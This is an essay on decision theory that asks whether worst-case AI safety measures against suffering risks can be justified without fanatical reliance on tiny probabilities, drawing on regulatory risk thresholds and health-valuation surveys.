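# Justifying worst-case AI safety measures without fanatical premises

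## The measures and the objection to them

Researchers in worst-case AI safety look for technical measures that make the outcomes of advanced AI that involve the most suffering less likely or less bad. Most of the AI safety field works instead on alignment, which means building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want them to pursue. The two aims overlap, but a measure that does nothing to stop an AI from going wrong can still greatly affect what happens afterwards.

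Researchers call the possibility of such an outcome an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, reserve the term for severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, notes that present-day animal farming does not qualify, because the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude. Rozas (2023), in *Tobias Baumann, Avoiding the Worst*, a review of Baumann's later book, objects that it is hard to say when a bad future becomes an astronomical one. This vagueness probably matters little in practice, since a future that fell just short of the threshold would also be worth preventing.

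Baumann, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorts s-risks by what causes the suffering. In an agential s-risk, somebody inflicts it on purpose. For example, one side in an escalating war might threaten to create vast suffering unless the other side yields, and then carry out the threat. In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is a by-product. An AI system might run enormous numbers of simulations to predict how people will behave, and the simulated minds might be able to suffer, though nobody wanted them to. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, the hunger, disease and predation that wild animals endure on Earth might turn out to be common on many planets. Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other two kinds, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth, and offers all the examples as informed guesses.

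### Where the measures come from

Gloor (2016) set out the idea in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report for the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), and credited the writer Brian Tomasik with its central thought. Gloor argued that many things have to go right for a really good future. The right people must build the first superintelligent AI, know how to give it values, and have described those values well, and they may also have to get its decision theory right. Avoiding the worst outcomes requires less, because it is easier to avoid some futures than to reach a particular one. Gloor called measures for avoiding the worst outcomes "fail-safe" in the modest sense that, if control fails, the AI causes less suffering than it would have without them.

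Baumann, in *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, used the broader name "worst-case AI safety". It covers fail-safe measures meant to prevent vast suffering, as well as some measures that have nothing to do with failed alignment. Baumann's example is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that designers could add even to a perfectly aligned AI so that anyone who wants to threaten it will aim the threat at something harmless.

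In a later comment under *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Gloor judged most of the 2016 ideas inapplicable and too "clumsy" compared with the most promising alignment approaches, and hoped instead for more research on bargaining, threats and surrogate goals. This objection is about engineering and would hold even if the reasoning about risk behind the proposals were flawless.

The proposals fall into three broad kinds. Some limit the damage when alignment partly fails, for instance through a simpler backup goal that takes over if the main one does not pass a safety check. Others guard against an inverted objective, which would make an AI pursue what its designers wanted it to avoid. A single flipped sign in a program could cause this. The rest make conflict between AI systems less destructive by changing how the systems bargain or respond to threats.

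### Expected value and fanaticism

Whether these measures deserve money and researchers depends on how much a small reduction in a terrible risk is worth. The standard tool for such questions is expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, so it ranks above saving four people for certain. Many people would accept that ranking, but such rankings become harder to accept when the probabilities are very small and the stakes very large.

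Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presented the difficulty as a dialogue, using the name that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had given it. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for a wallet containing 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises a large return tomorrow. Pascal at first resists, as most people would, because he finds larger offers less believable. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how probable it is that they are real and that the mugger will use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days, which exceeds the one happy day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over. In Yudkowsky's original version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical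 number of people instead of promising a reward, which brings the story closer to s-risks.

The same problem arises without a dishonest mugger, as Wilkinson shows in *In defence of fanaticism* with an example called Dyson's Wager. A donor has $2,000 and a choice of two charities. The first distributes bednets and will certainly prevent one death from malaria. The second does speculative research on computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be everywhere in the far future and that the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed as a medium for computation. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, the research might allow infinitely many blissful lives that would otherwise never exist. Suppose the chance that the donation makes the difference is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, where 10¹⁰⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The research still has the higher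 expected value, and would even if the $2,000 could save a billion people from malaria. The number of new lives does not have to be infinite. At those odds, any finite number above 10¹⁰⁰ outweighs the one life saved, if each life counts the same.

Fanaticism is the general claim behind such verdicts. In Wilkinson's definition, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a chance ε of getting V, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be has to accept this, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V exceeds v/ε. Preventing suffering also counts as a gain, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing enough of it will outweigh any ordinary good that the same money could certainly do.

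### From rare outcomes to priorities

The argument for worst-case measures that attracts the charge of fanaticism is that rare, extreme outcomes contain most expected suffering, so preventing them should come first. Baumann examined the premise in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), calling it the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis, and formalized it. If all possible futures are ranked by how much suffering they contain, S(α) is the part of expected suffering that comes from the worst fraction α, measured by probability, and S(1) is the whole. One version of the hypothesis is S(0.01)/S(1) > 0.5, meaning that the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of expected suffering.

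This can easily happen. Suppose, for illustration, that the future contains 1 unit of suffering with probability 99% and 1,000 units with probability 1%. Expected suffering is 0.99 + 10 = 10.99 units, and the worst 1% of outcomes accounts for 91% of it. Focusing on those outcomes is not fanatical, since 1% is not a tiny probability. But if we add a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units, that outcome alone contributes 1,000 units, almost 99% of the new total. Someone who cannot quite rule it out would end up planning around it, even with no other evidence for it.

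Baumann found only moderate support for the hypothesis. Deaths in war and damage from natural disasters do follow heavy-tailed distributions, in which the few largest cases make up much of the total. Yet people do not organise their lives around a conceivable earthquake that kills half the population. For future suffering Baumann suggested a log-normal distribution, which arises when many independent factors multiply together. How much of the total falls in the worst cases then depends on the parameter σ, which measures the spread, and nobody has a good estimate of σ for the future of civilisation. The worst 1% of cases account for about 9% of the total if σ is 1, 37% if it is 2 and 75% if it is 3.

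The inference to priorities is shakier than the premise. As Baumann points out, some outcomes may contain so much suffering precisely because suffering is hard to prevent in them, in which case effort should go elsewhere. A heavy tail also need not consist of a few scenarios. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* illustrates this with word frequencies. In a standard collection of American English texts, 0.27% of the distinct words account for half of the text, but that is still 135 words. Baumann ended up recommending that a significant fraction of resources go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes, which is a good deal milder than the argument critics object to.

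### Why critics object, and why Wilkinson does not

Fanaticism puts people off mainly because the sacrifices it demands are almost certain to be wasted. The donor in Dyson's Wager lets a person die and will almost surely achieve nothing by it. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, calls the view extremely counterintuitive and holds that common sense requires something more moderate. Fanatics can also be exploited by anyone who claims that enough is at stake. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a quiet pub wants a pint and doesn't need to invoke magic to get it. The mugger needs only plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute but realistic chance that an everyday action will affect it.

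Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to avoid this problem, including ignoring probabilities below some threshold and capping the utility that any outcome can contribute, so that bigger promises eventually stop mattering. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that expected value is a good guide over very many repetitions, when gains and losses average out, but not in such cases, because a human life is too short for the astronomical prize ever to turn up.

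People who work on s-risks take the objection seriously. Sotala and Gloor concede that if s-risks were exceedingly unlikely, there would be little reason to care about them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* raises Pascal's mugging against its own field and replies that the combined probability is not low enough to neglect, because many separate pathways lead to vast suffering. Both replies dispute how unlikely s-risks are without challenging the critics' principle.

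Wilkinson challenges the principle, agreeing that the intuition against fanaticism is strong but arguing that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor in general. In one study, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Wilkinson answers Monton's point about the shortness of a human life by noting that how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless agents, and across all of them even gambles with a very small chance of success may succeed. The main case for fanaticism, though, rests on what its opponents have to accept instead.

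A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. It seems better still to accept another proportional reduction of the same size if vastly more lives could be saved. After roughly 230 million such trades, the chance of success is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If every trade was an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. An opponent can reply that at some point no number of additional lives makes up for a further loss of probability, and Wilkinson grants that this may seem like a minor drawback.

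The difficulty of rejecting fanaticism looks larger once the stakes vary. Suppose an opponent of fanaticism holds that no prize at probability ε, however big, beats a sure gain of v. If a big enough prize at ε would beat some smaller sure gain, then multiplying everything at stake by the same factor can reverse the ranking, even though the choice keeps its structure and each additional life is worth as much as the one before. If no prize at ε beats even the smallest sure gain, then somewhere between ε and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as one likes, such that no prize at the lower one is better than a tiny prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

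The last two arguments, which Wilkinson considers the most powerful, concern events that nobody can now affect. A donor may be unsure how much happiness and misery ancient Egypt contained, and so be unsure of the total value of the world, whichever charity gets the money. Suppose this uncertainty has the right shape, such as a sufficiently wide Cauchy distribution, which has very thick tails. Adding it to both options then gives the gamble at least as good a chance as the sure thing of reaching every level of total value, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Hardly anyone denies that such an option is better. So opponents of fanaticism must prefer the gamble because they are unsure about Egypt, even though they would refuse it without that uncertainty.

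In Wilkinson's next version, the uncertainty is about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. The argument assumes that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes how the options rank, since otherwise the choice would depend on what actually happened there. Opponents then know that the gamble would look no better than the sure thing whatever the archaeologists found, yet they must prefer the gamble until they learn the findings.

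These are real drawbacks, though someone who finds Dyson's Wager intolerable may decide to accept them. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defends the intermediate position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its denial. If Tarsney is right, a funder can give little weight to one-in-a-trillion chances without making a mistake, and an argument for safety measures that requires fanaticism gives such a funder no reason to act. Accepting fanaticism would not be enough to justify the measures either, because they would have to compete with positronium research and every other long shot for which somebody can describe a larger benefit.

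Advocates have also relied on a premise about values, not only on tiny probabilities. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* treats the choice between alignment and worst-case measures as mainly a question of values. People who put preventing severe suffering above everything else will favour worst-case measures, while those who place great value on a utopian future will tend to favour alignment. Many of the people who fund, regulate and build AI systems would reject both that priority on suffering and the reliance on tiny probabilities. Do the measures still deserve support if their advocates give up both the tiny probabilities and any special moral weight on suffering?

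## Testing whether an argument relies on tiny probabilities

One way to test whether an argument relies on tiny probabilities is to remove the tail of the estimate, meaning its very improbable, very extreme outcomes, and recalculate. If the recommendation changes, the argument is tail-dependent. The test takes only multiplication, but careless choices can bias the result in either direction.

### Removing the tail and capping the harm

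Start by listing the bad outcomes that the measure might affect. For each one, write down its probability p without the measure, its harm H, and the fraction r by which the measure would lower its expected harm. The expected benefit B is the sum of the products:

B = p₁H₁r₁ + p₂H₂r₂ + …

The measure is worth taking if B is greater than its cost C, measured as the harm that the same money and effort could have prevented elsewhere.

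A measure can help by making an outcome less likely or by making it less bad, and r covers both. If a measure lowers the probability by 10% and the harm by 20%, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the expected harm remains, so r is 0.28. Each outcome needs its own r, because a measure that works well against an ordinary failure may do nothing against an extreme one. If a measure would increase the expected harm from an outcome, r is negative for that outcome.

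We can test the argument by choosing a cut-off probability in advance, deleting every outcome less likely than that, and counting any remaining harm above a cap K as K. If B still exceeds C, the argument does not depend on the deleted outcomes or on harm beyond K. Using the cap in this test does not require believing that suffering stops mattering at K.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing 10¹⁰ units of harm and a 1 in 10⁸ chance of causing 10²⁰ units. The expected harms are 10⁸ and 10¹² units, so the extreme outcome accounts for 99.99% of the total. A measure that costs 1,000 units would cut both risks by 0.1%. Its expected benefit is 10⁵ + 10⁹ units, about a million times its cost. Without the extreme outcome, the benefit falls to 10⁵ units, which is still a hundred times the cost. Also capping harm at 10¹⁰ units would not change that benefit.

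Improbable outcomes can therefore make up most of an estimate of expected suffering without changing the conclusion. Even if nearly all expected suffering lies in such outcomes, an argument for preventing it is not necessarily fanatical.

The result of the test depends on the measure's cost as well as the risk. If the same measure cost a million units, its expected benefit would be about a thousand times its cost with the tail included, but only a tenth of its cost without it. In this example, the argument depends on the tail at any cost between 100,000 and about a billion units. A measure that worked only against the extreme outcome would fail the test whatever its cost, because removing that outcome would leave no benefit.

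Deleting improbable outcomes is not enough by itself, because an advocate can easily list the outcomes in a way that keeps the improbable ones. Suppose the advocate merges the two outcomes into one called "the AI system causes a catastrophe". The merged outcome has a probability of just over 1 in 100 and an average harm of about 10¹⁴ units. A cut-off of one in a million won't remove it, although almost all of that average comes from the 1 in 10⁸ case. A harm cap of 10¹⁰ units brings the benefit of the measure back down to about 100,000 units.

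A critic can cheat in the other direction by splitting an outcome into many less likely ones. The 1 in 100 outcome could become 100,000 equally likely variants, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, which the critic then deletes one at a time. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives a version that splits time instead, in which a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. So the analyst should settle the time period and the list of outcomes before calculating, and should keep together variants that the measure affects in the same way.

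Any particular K is somewhat arbitrary, so it is more informative to report the cap at which the benefit equals the cost. In the illustration, with the extreme outcome removed, this cap is 1,000 ÷ (10⁻² × 10⁻³) = 10⁸ units, a hundredth of the 10¹⁰ units of harm in the 1 in 100 outcome. The benefit therefore covers the cost unless the 10¹⁰ figure is more than a hundred times too high.

The cap is harder to apply to measures that make an outcome less bad. If a measure halves a harm of 10²⁰ units and the cap is 10¹⁰, the harm exceeds the cap both before and after, so on a strict reading the measure achieves nothing. The alternative is to apply r to the capped harm, which credits the measure with halving 10¹⁰ units. This seems fairer, since the cap is meant to stop enormous harms from determining the result, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for the strict version too.

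### Where to put the cut-off

The cut-off should come from a source independent of the argument being tested. Safety regulators are a natural source, because they impose real costs to prevent improbable disasters and publish the probabilities they use. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for airliners, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a maximum rate for each kind of dangerous failure. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes which risks from work HSE regards as tolerable. In 2025 HSE was moving this framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts how the commission arrived at its safety goals for nuclear power plants.

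| Regulator | Event | Probability | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAA | One particular kind of failure that would kill several people, usually destroying the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Maximum for each kind of failure |
| HSE | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | Upper limit of what is tolerable |
| HSE | Death of a member of the public from a risk that others impose | 1 in 10,000 a year | Upper limit of what is tolerable |
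| HSE | Death of any one person | 1 in a million a year | Broadly acceptable below this |
| HSE | An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | Upper limit of what is tolerable |
| NRC | Severe damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Benchmark from 1990, not a requirement |
| NRC | A large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor-year | Guideline that the NRC proposed for study in 1986 |

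The aviation figure does not seem to be a precedent for acting on one-in-a-billion chances, because it is one kind of failure's share of a larger limit. In the 1960s, British regulators working on the Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the aircraft's systems and concluded that systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours. Checking every possible failure against a combined limit was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 1 in a billion per flight hour. The FAA has kept the number and says that it is not a goal for the accident rate.

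It is also a rate per hour, and airliners fly for many hours. If a fleet flew 100 million hours, a failure at exactly that rate would have about a 1 in 10 chance of happening at least once. Similarly, a hundred reactors running for 50 years make 5,000 reactor-years. At the rates in the table, the chance of at least one instance of severe core damage over that time would be about 40%, and the chance of a large release about 1 in 200. Regulators who work with these very small numbers are mostly dealing with moderate total risks, expressed per flight hour or per reactor-year.

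HSE's figure of 1 in a million doesn't support ignoring smaller risks. The regulator doesn't usually demand further action below that level, but it still expects companies to take any precaution that is reasonably practicable. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Great Britain each year, and HSE still took firm enforcement action where appropriate, with particular concern about landlords who skipped safety checks. It also holds that society finds some risks unacceptable because of their consequences, however unlikely they are. An advocate who has promised not to rely on tiny probabilities can't appeal to that last view.

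Regulators also do not treat a low calculated probability as proof of safety. The FAA does not accept a calculation as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen, and it does not normally allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. In 1990 the NRC judged the uncertainties in its risk estimates too large to use numerical risk targets as licensing standards, even though it and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had been regulating reactors for decades. Risk estimates for advanced AI are much less certain.

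In 2022, Gregory Lewis, who works on risks to humanity's survival, used everyday safety practice of this kind to argue that a risk of one in a million or more should not prompt worries about Pascal's mugging. People routinely prevent, mitigate or insure against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and generally consider this prudent. If such probabilities were too small to act on, much of this work would be a mistake.

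Lewis's main example is engine failure. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash as a result. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before each take-off, even though the typical pilot who skipped the practice would come to no harm. Lewis grants that society may overspend on some of these precautions, but that would only mean that their costs exceed their benefits, an ordinary objection unrelated to Pascal's mugging. He also accepts that much smaller probabilities may warrant different treatment, and finds it reasonable to call 1 in 10 billion Pascalian.

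The flying example is persuasive largely because flights are repeated. With millions of flights a year, a precaution that almost never matters on any one flight still prevents crashes over time, whereas humanity may get only one transition to advanced AI. Asteroids are a better comparison. Lewis puts the rate of impacts large enough to devastate the planet at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and most people are glad that astronomers survey the sky for such asteroids. But these surveys also find smaller asteroids, which hit more often, so support for the surveys doesn't quite show that people would pay to prevent only the largest impacts.

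A commenter on Lewis's argument suggested that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. Astronomical records might justify acting on a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting an impact, whereas a largely made-up number could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis thought this reasonable but preferred to reduce the estimate to allow for weak evidence, then take the reduced figure at face value. That seems right for s-risks, where there are no accident statistics. An advocate whose first guess is 1 in 1,000, but who has little confidence in the reasoning behind it, should reduce that figure before testing whether the argument relies on tiny probabilities.

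With that adjustment, a reasonable cut-off is one in a million over the whole period the decision covers. The verdict in the illustration is the same for any cut-off from just above 1 in 10⁸ up to 1 in 100. This stability is worth checking for, because an argument that succeeds at one in a million but fails at one in 100,000 depends on setting the cut-off more precisely than anyone can.

### Whose chance of making a difference?

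The probabilities so far have been those of outcomes, but fanaticism, as Wilkinson defines it, concerns gambles. Someone who gives money to a safety measure is gambling on whether the gift will make any difference. In the illustration, a measure that prevents 0.1% of a 1 in 100 risk has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the outcome. If the effect is proportional to the money given, a donor who pays a thousandth of the measure's cost has a 1 in 100 million chance of averting it. That is the same probability as that of the extreme outcome the test deleted, even though the donor is trying to prevent a fairly likely disaster and can expect a hundredfold return.

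The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on a plausible danger that the victim has only a tiny chance of affecting. Showing that s-risks are reasonably likely therefore does not fully answer the charge of fanaticism, at least when the argument is addressed to someone who controls very little, because that person's chance of reducing the risk may still be tiny.

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* names Monton and Kosonen among the philosophers who argue for ignoring outcomes with small enough probabilities. On that view, the donor would keep the money. But if every donor does this, nobody funds the measure, even though a single funder paying for all of it would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the outcome.

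The chance that a measure helps also depends on how it works. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening. A measure that prevents it in 0.1% of the cases where it would have happened has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping, while one that reliably makes it 0.1% less bad has a 1 in 100 chance. Both have the same r and the same expected benefit, but a person who dislikes long shots has a reason to prefer the second, provided that it really is reliable.

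Advocates often compare an individual's work on AI safety to voting, and the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* treats the two cases as fundamentally similar. Lewis notes that early work put the chance that one vote decides an election with n voters at k/n, where k is between 1 and 10 depending on how close the race is. Suppose 20 million people vote and the better government would be worth $100 to each of them. With k = 1, a vote has a 1 in 20 million chance of producing $2 billion of benefit, so its expected value is $100. Doubling the electorate halves the chance but doubles the benefit, so the expected value stays the same. A rule against acting on chances below one in a million would exclude this reason for voting in any election with more than 10 million voters, even with k = 10.

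This is a good argument against applying the rule mechanically, though some people will answer that they vote out of duty and never thought their vote would decide anything. The comparison with AI safety is looser than it looks, because votes add up by a known rule and the voters together are certain to determine who wins, whereas everyone working on worst-case measures might fail together. Voting shows that a small share in a large effect can be worth having, but a separate argument is needed to show that work on worst-case measures would have a large effect.

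A related reply appeals to what people can do collectively. *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* argues that any one person is unlikely to prevent an AI catastrophe, but that it would be absurd to conclude that nobody should try. This is a convincing reason for the group to act, but it doesn't yet give a particular donor a reason to contribute, since the donor may think that others will give enough anyway or that too few will give for one more donation to matter.

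Lewis's example of crossing a road might close the gap. On his rough figures for the UK, crossing once without looking carries a risk of injury of about 8 in a million. Hardly anyone concludes that looking is pointless, because the habit is what matters. At that rate, a person who crossed once a day for 50 years without looking would have roughly a 1 in 7 chance of being hurt. But the pedestrian makes all of those crossings, while a donor makes one contribution and has no control over anyone else's. The example fits a large foundation that funds many projects, or donors who agree to pool their money, better than it fits someone giving alone.

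Counting the chance that a larger group succeeds does not justify every long shot, because some efforts do not add up. If everybody in the city handed over a wallet to Bostrom's mugger, the mugger would be no more likely to have magical powers. Contributions to engineering can add up, as when one team finds a flaw in a safeguard and another repairs it. An advocate who relies on the group's chance therefore has to explain how the members' work combines, and which shared assumptions, if false, could make all of it useless.

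Kaczmarek offers the lone donor another defence, one that doesn't depend on other people. In a case called Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. In exchange for your pocket change, he will release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for the same change and promises to use a magic spell to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. Many people would pay the warlord but not the man, even if both offers had the same expected value. To explain this, Kaczmarek proposes that people are permitted to ignore outlandish outcomes, roughly those that could happen only if the world worked in ways they scarcely believe in. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it is consistent with how people think the weather works.

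On this view, a donor with a 1 in 100 million chance of averting an ordinary software failure is closer to Moonshot than to Mugger. The more speculative s-risks are harder to place. A flipped sign in a program is an ordinary error, but astronomical numbers of suffering simulations are possible only if software can suffer, which some people reject and others think quite likely. Kaczmarek would let people ignore an outcome only if their combined confidence in all the theories that allow it is tiny, so anyone seriously unsure about digital minds would have to keep such scenarios in the calculation. The proposal also does not settle whether the donor's effect is more likely to be good than bad.

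Checking for offsetting chances matters more as the probabilities get smaller. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, argue that Pascal can discount the mugger's offer if there are many similar chances of a great reward for refusing, which the mugger has not mentioned. Likewise, a donor who can describe one way a gift might prevent a catastrophe should look for ways that keeping the money, or spending it on something else, might also prevent one. If the donor has no reason to think either set of possibilities is more likely, the benefit cancels out. A known mechanism, such as a safety check that demonstrably catches a particular fault, is a reason to think the benefit does not cancel out.

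The difficulty largely disappears for whoever decides for a whole system. British law already gives the primary duty to those who create the risk. HSE says that whoever creates a risk at work is legally responsible for controlling it. An aircraft manufacturer chooses the design for every plane of a given type, and a developer could similarly build a measure into every AI system it releases. In the illustration, that developer would have the full 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the outcome, ten times the cut-off. A government that required all developers to adopt the measure would be in a similar position.

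Even here, the probability has to be the decision-maker's own chance of averting the outcome. If five developers contributed equally to the risk and only one adopted the measure, that developer's chance would be 1 in 500,000. A campaigner with a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading a developer to adopt the measure everywhere would again have a 1 in 100 million chance of averting the outcome. So the measure may be easy for a company to justify even if a person lobbying for it is very unlikely to make a difference.

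### Mixing up the levels

Many weak arguments on both sides combine a number for an individual with a number for the group. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a research programme costs a million units and would reduce the chance of 10¹⁰ units of harm, initially 1 in 100, by 10%. One donor gives 100 units, a ten-thousandth of the budget, and has a proportional effect.

| Calculation | Chance of averting the outcome | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit divided by cost |
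| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole programme | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 1 million | 10 |
| One donor | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Programme's benefit with donor's cost | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
| Donor's benefit with programme's cost | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.001 |

The programme and the donor's gift have the same ratio of benefit to cost. An advocate who compares the whole programme's benefit with the cost of the gift alone overstates this ratio for the gift by a factor of 10,000, and a critic who compares the gift's small effect with the whole programme's budget understates it by the same factor.

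Mistakes of this size are fairly easy to spot once somebody writes the numbers down, but it is easier to miss when someone switches from the probability of the risk to the probability of making a difference partway through a conversation. For example, a donor asks whether the case is fanatical, and the advocate correctly answers that the risk is 1 in 100. The advocate then asks the donor to give because the expected return is tenfold. This is also true, but that return comes from a 1 in 10 million chance of making a difference, and the donor was worried about acting on chances like that. Critics do the reverse when they call a 1 in 100 risk Pascalian because one person can do so little about it.

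The remedy is to name the decision-maker at the start and use their own probability, benefit and cost throughout. The lone donor then has to accept expected-value reasoning at a probability of 1 in 10 million, a reason to count the group's chance instead, or a reason to ignore only outlandish outcomes. A developer or government that pays for the whole programme needs none of these premises, because its own chance of averting the outcome is 1 in 1,000.

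## Choosing moral premises that most views share

A non-negligible probability of a worst-case outcome gives people a reason to act only if they also accept some moral premise. The weaker the premise, the more people can accept the argument. Three modest premises seem to be enough: some lives are worse than no life at all, severe suffering is a strong reason to act but doesn't override every other reason, and anyone who creates a risk for others owes them reasonable precautions.

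The argument depends on the claim that some lives are worse than no life because many victims of an s-risk, such as suffering minds created by an AI system, would not otherwise exist. Someone who thought any existence was better than none would see nothing to prevent in these cases. None of the three claims requires giving suffering more weight than happiness.

### States that people rate as worse than death

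Health economists have been asking the public about states of health worse than death for decades, because health services have to compare treatments that extend life with treatments that relieve pain. Their standard tool is the EQ-5D, a questionnaire on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels of severity for each, which makes 243 states of health, and the newer one has five, which makes 3,125. Researchers interview members of the public and work out a value for every state, on a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is being dead. A negative value means that, on average, people would rather be dead than in that state.

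*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen and colleagues, 2026) bases its values on interviews with 1,200 adults. The worst health state has a value of −0.567. For very bad states, the interviewer describes ten years in perfect health followed by ten years in the state, and asks how many years in perfect health, followed by death, would be just as good. A value of −0.567 corresponds to an answer of about 4.3 years, so people would give up about 5.7 years of perfect health to avoid ten years in the worst state. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on what treatments to use, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

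The share of states below zero varies a great deal between studies. It was about a third in the UK values from the 1990s. For England, *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin and colleagues, 2018) put it at 5.1%, with a lowest value of −0.285. NICE did not recommend those values because independent reviewers had concerns about the data and the modelling, according to its *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026). In the American values compared in *EQ-5D-5L measurement properties are superior to EQ-5D-3L across the continuum of health*, 4.1% of states are below zero on the older questionnaire and 19.8% on the newer one. The argument only requires that some states fall below zero, and some do in every one of these studies.

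The differences matter for anyone who wants to use the exact numbers. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 NICE decisions with the new values. For non-cancer treatments that improve life without extending it, the estimated benefit fell by 37.5% on average.

Healthy people may also misjudge what illness is like. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed 6,611 Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 whose health had a negative value on the old UK scale. About 45% of the 115 called themselves happy or fairly happy, and fewer than 15% were very dissatisfied with their lives. People adapt to poor health, so a negative value doesn't show that a particular person's life isn't worth living. Adaptation is less reassuring about agential s-risks, where whoever inflicts the suffering could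 try to stop the victims from getting used to it.

In these interviews, people compare a bad state with dying, which is not quite the same as never having lived. Some people also believe, often for religious reasons, that life is always worth having. They can still agree that a person is better off living without agony than with it. That premise is enough to support measures that make an outcome less painful, but not measures that prevent the victims from ever existing.

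### How much suffering weighs against happiness

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world or a life that mixed extreme happiness, like falling in love, with extreme unhappiness, like being tortured. Those who imagined a world of 1,000 people were asked what percentage would have to be happy for that world to be better than no world. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

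The participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love. To check this, Caviola and colleagues told 278 other people that the good and bad experiences were mild and equally intense, and that anyone who had an hour of each would consider the two hours neutral overall. The average answer for a population fell to 62%, or about 1.6 to one. The most common answer was 51%, so many people gave happiness and suffering almost equal weight.

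The asymmetry disappeared when participants were asked about adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no change, 157 participants gave an average of 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one, so the improvement and the deterioration were about the same size. *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* suggests that the wording of the earlier questions may explain the conflict. It also raises the possibility that the answers reflect random behaviour by people forced into a utilitarian framework rather than real moral intuitions. In another of the experiments, participants preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average level of happiness. The surveys are decent evidence that most people care about both happiness and suffering, but they give little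 support for any particular exchange rate between the two.

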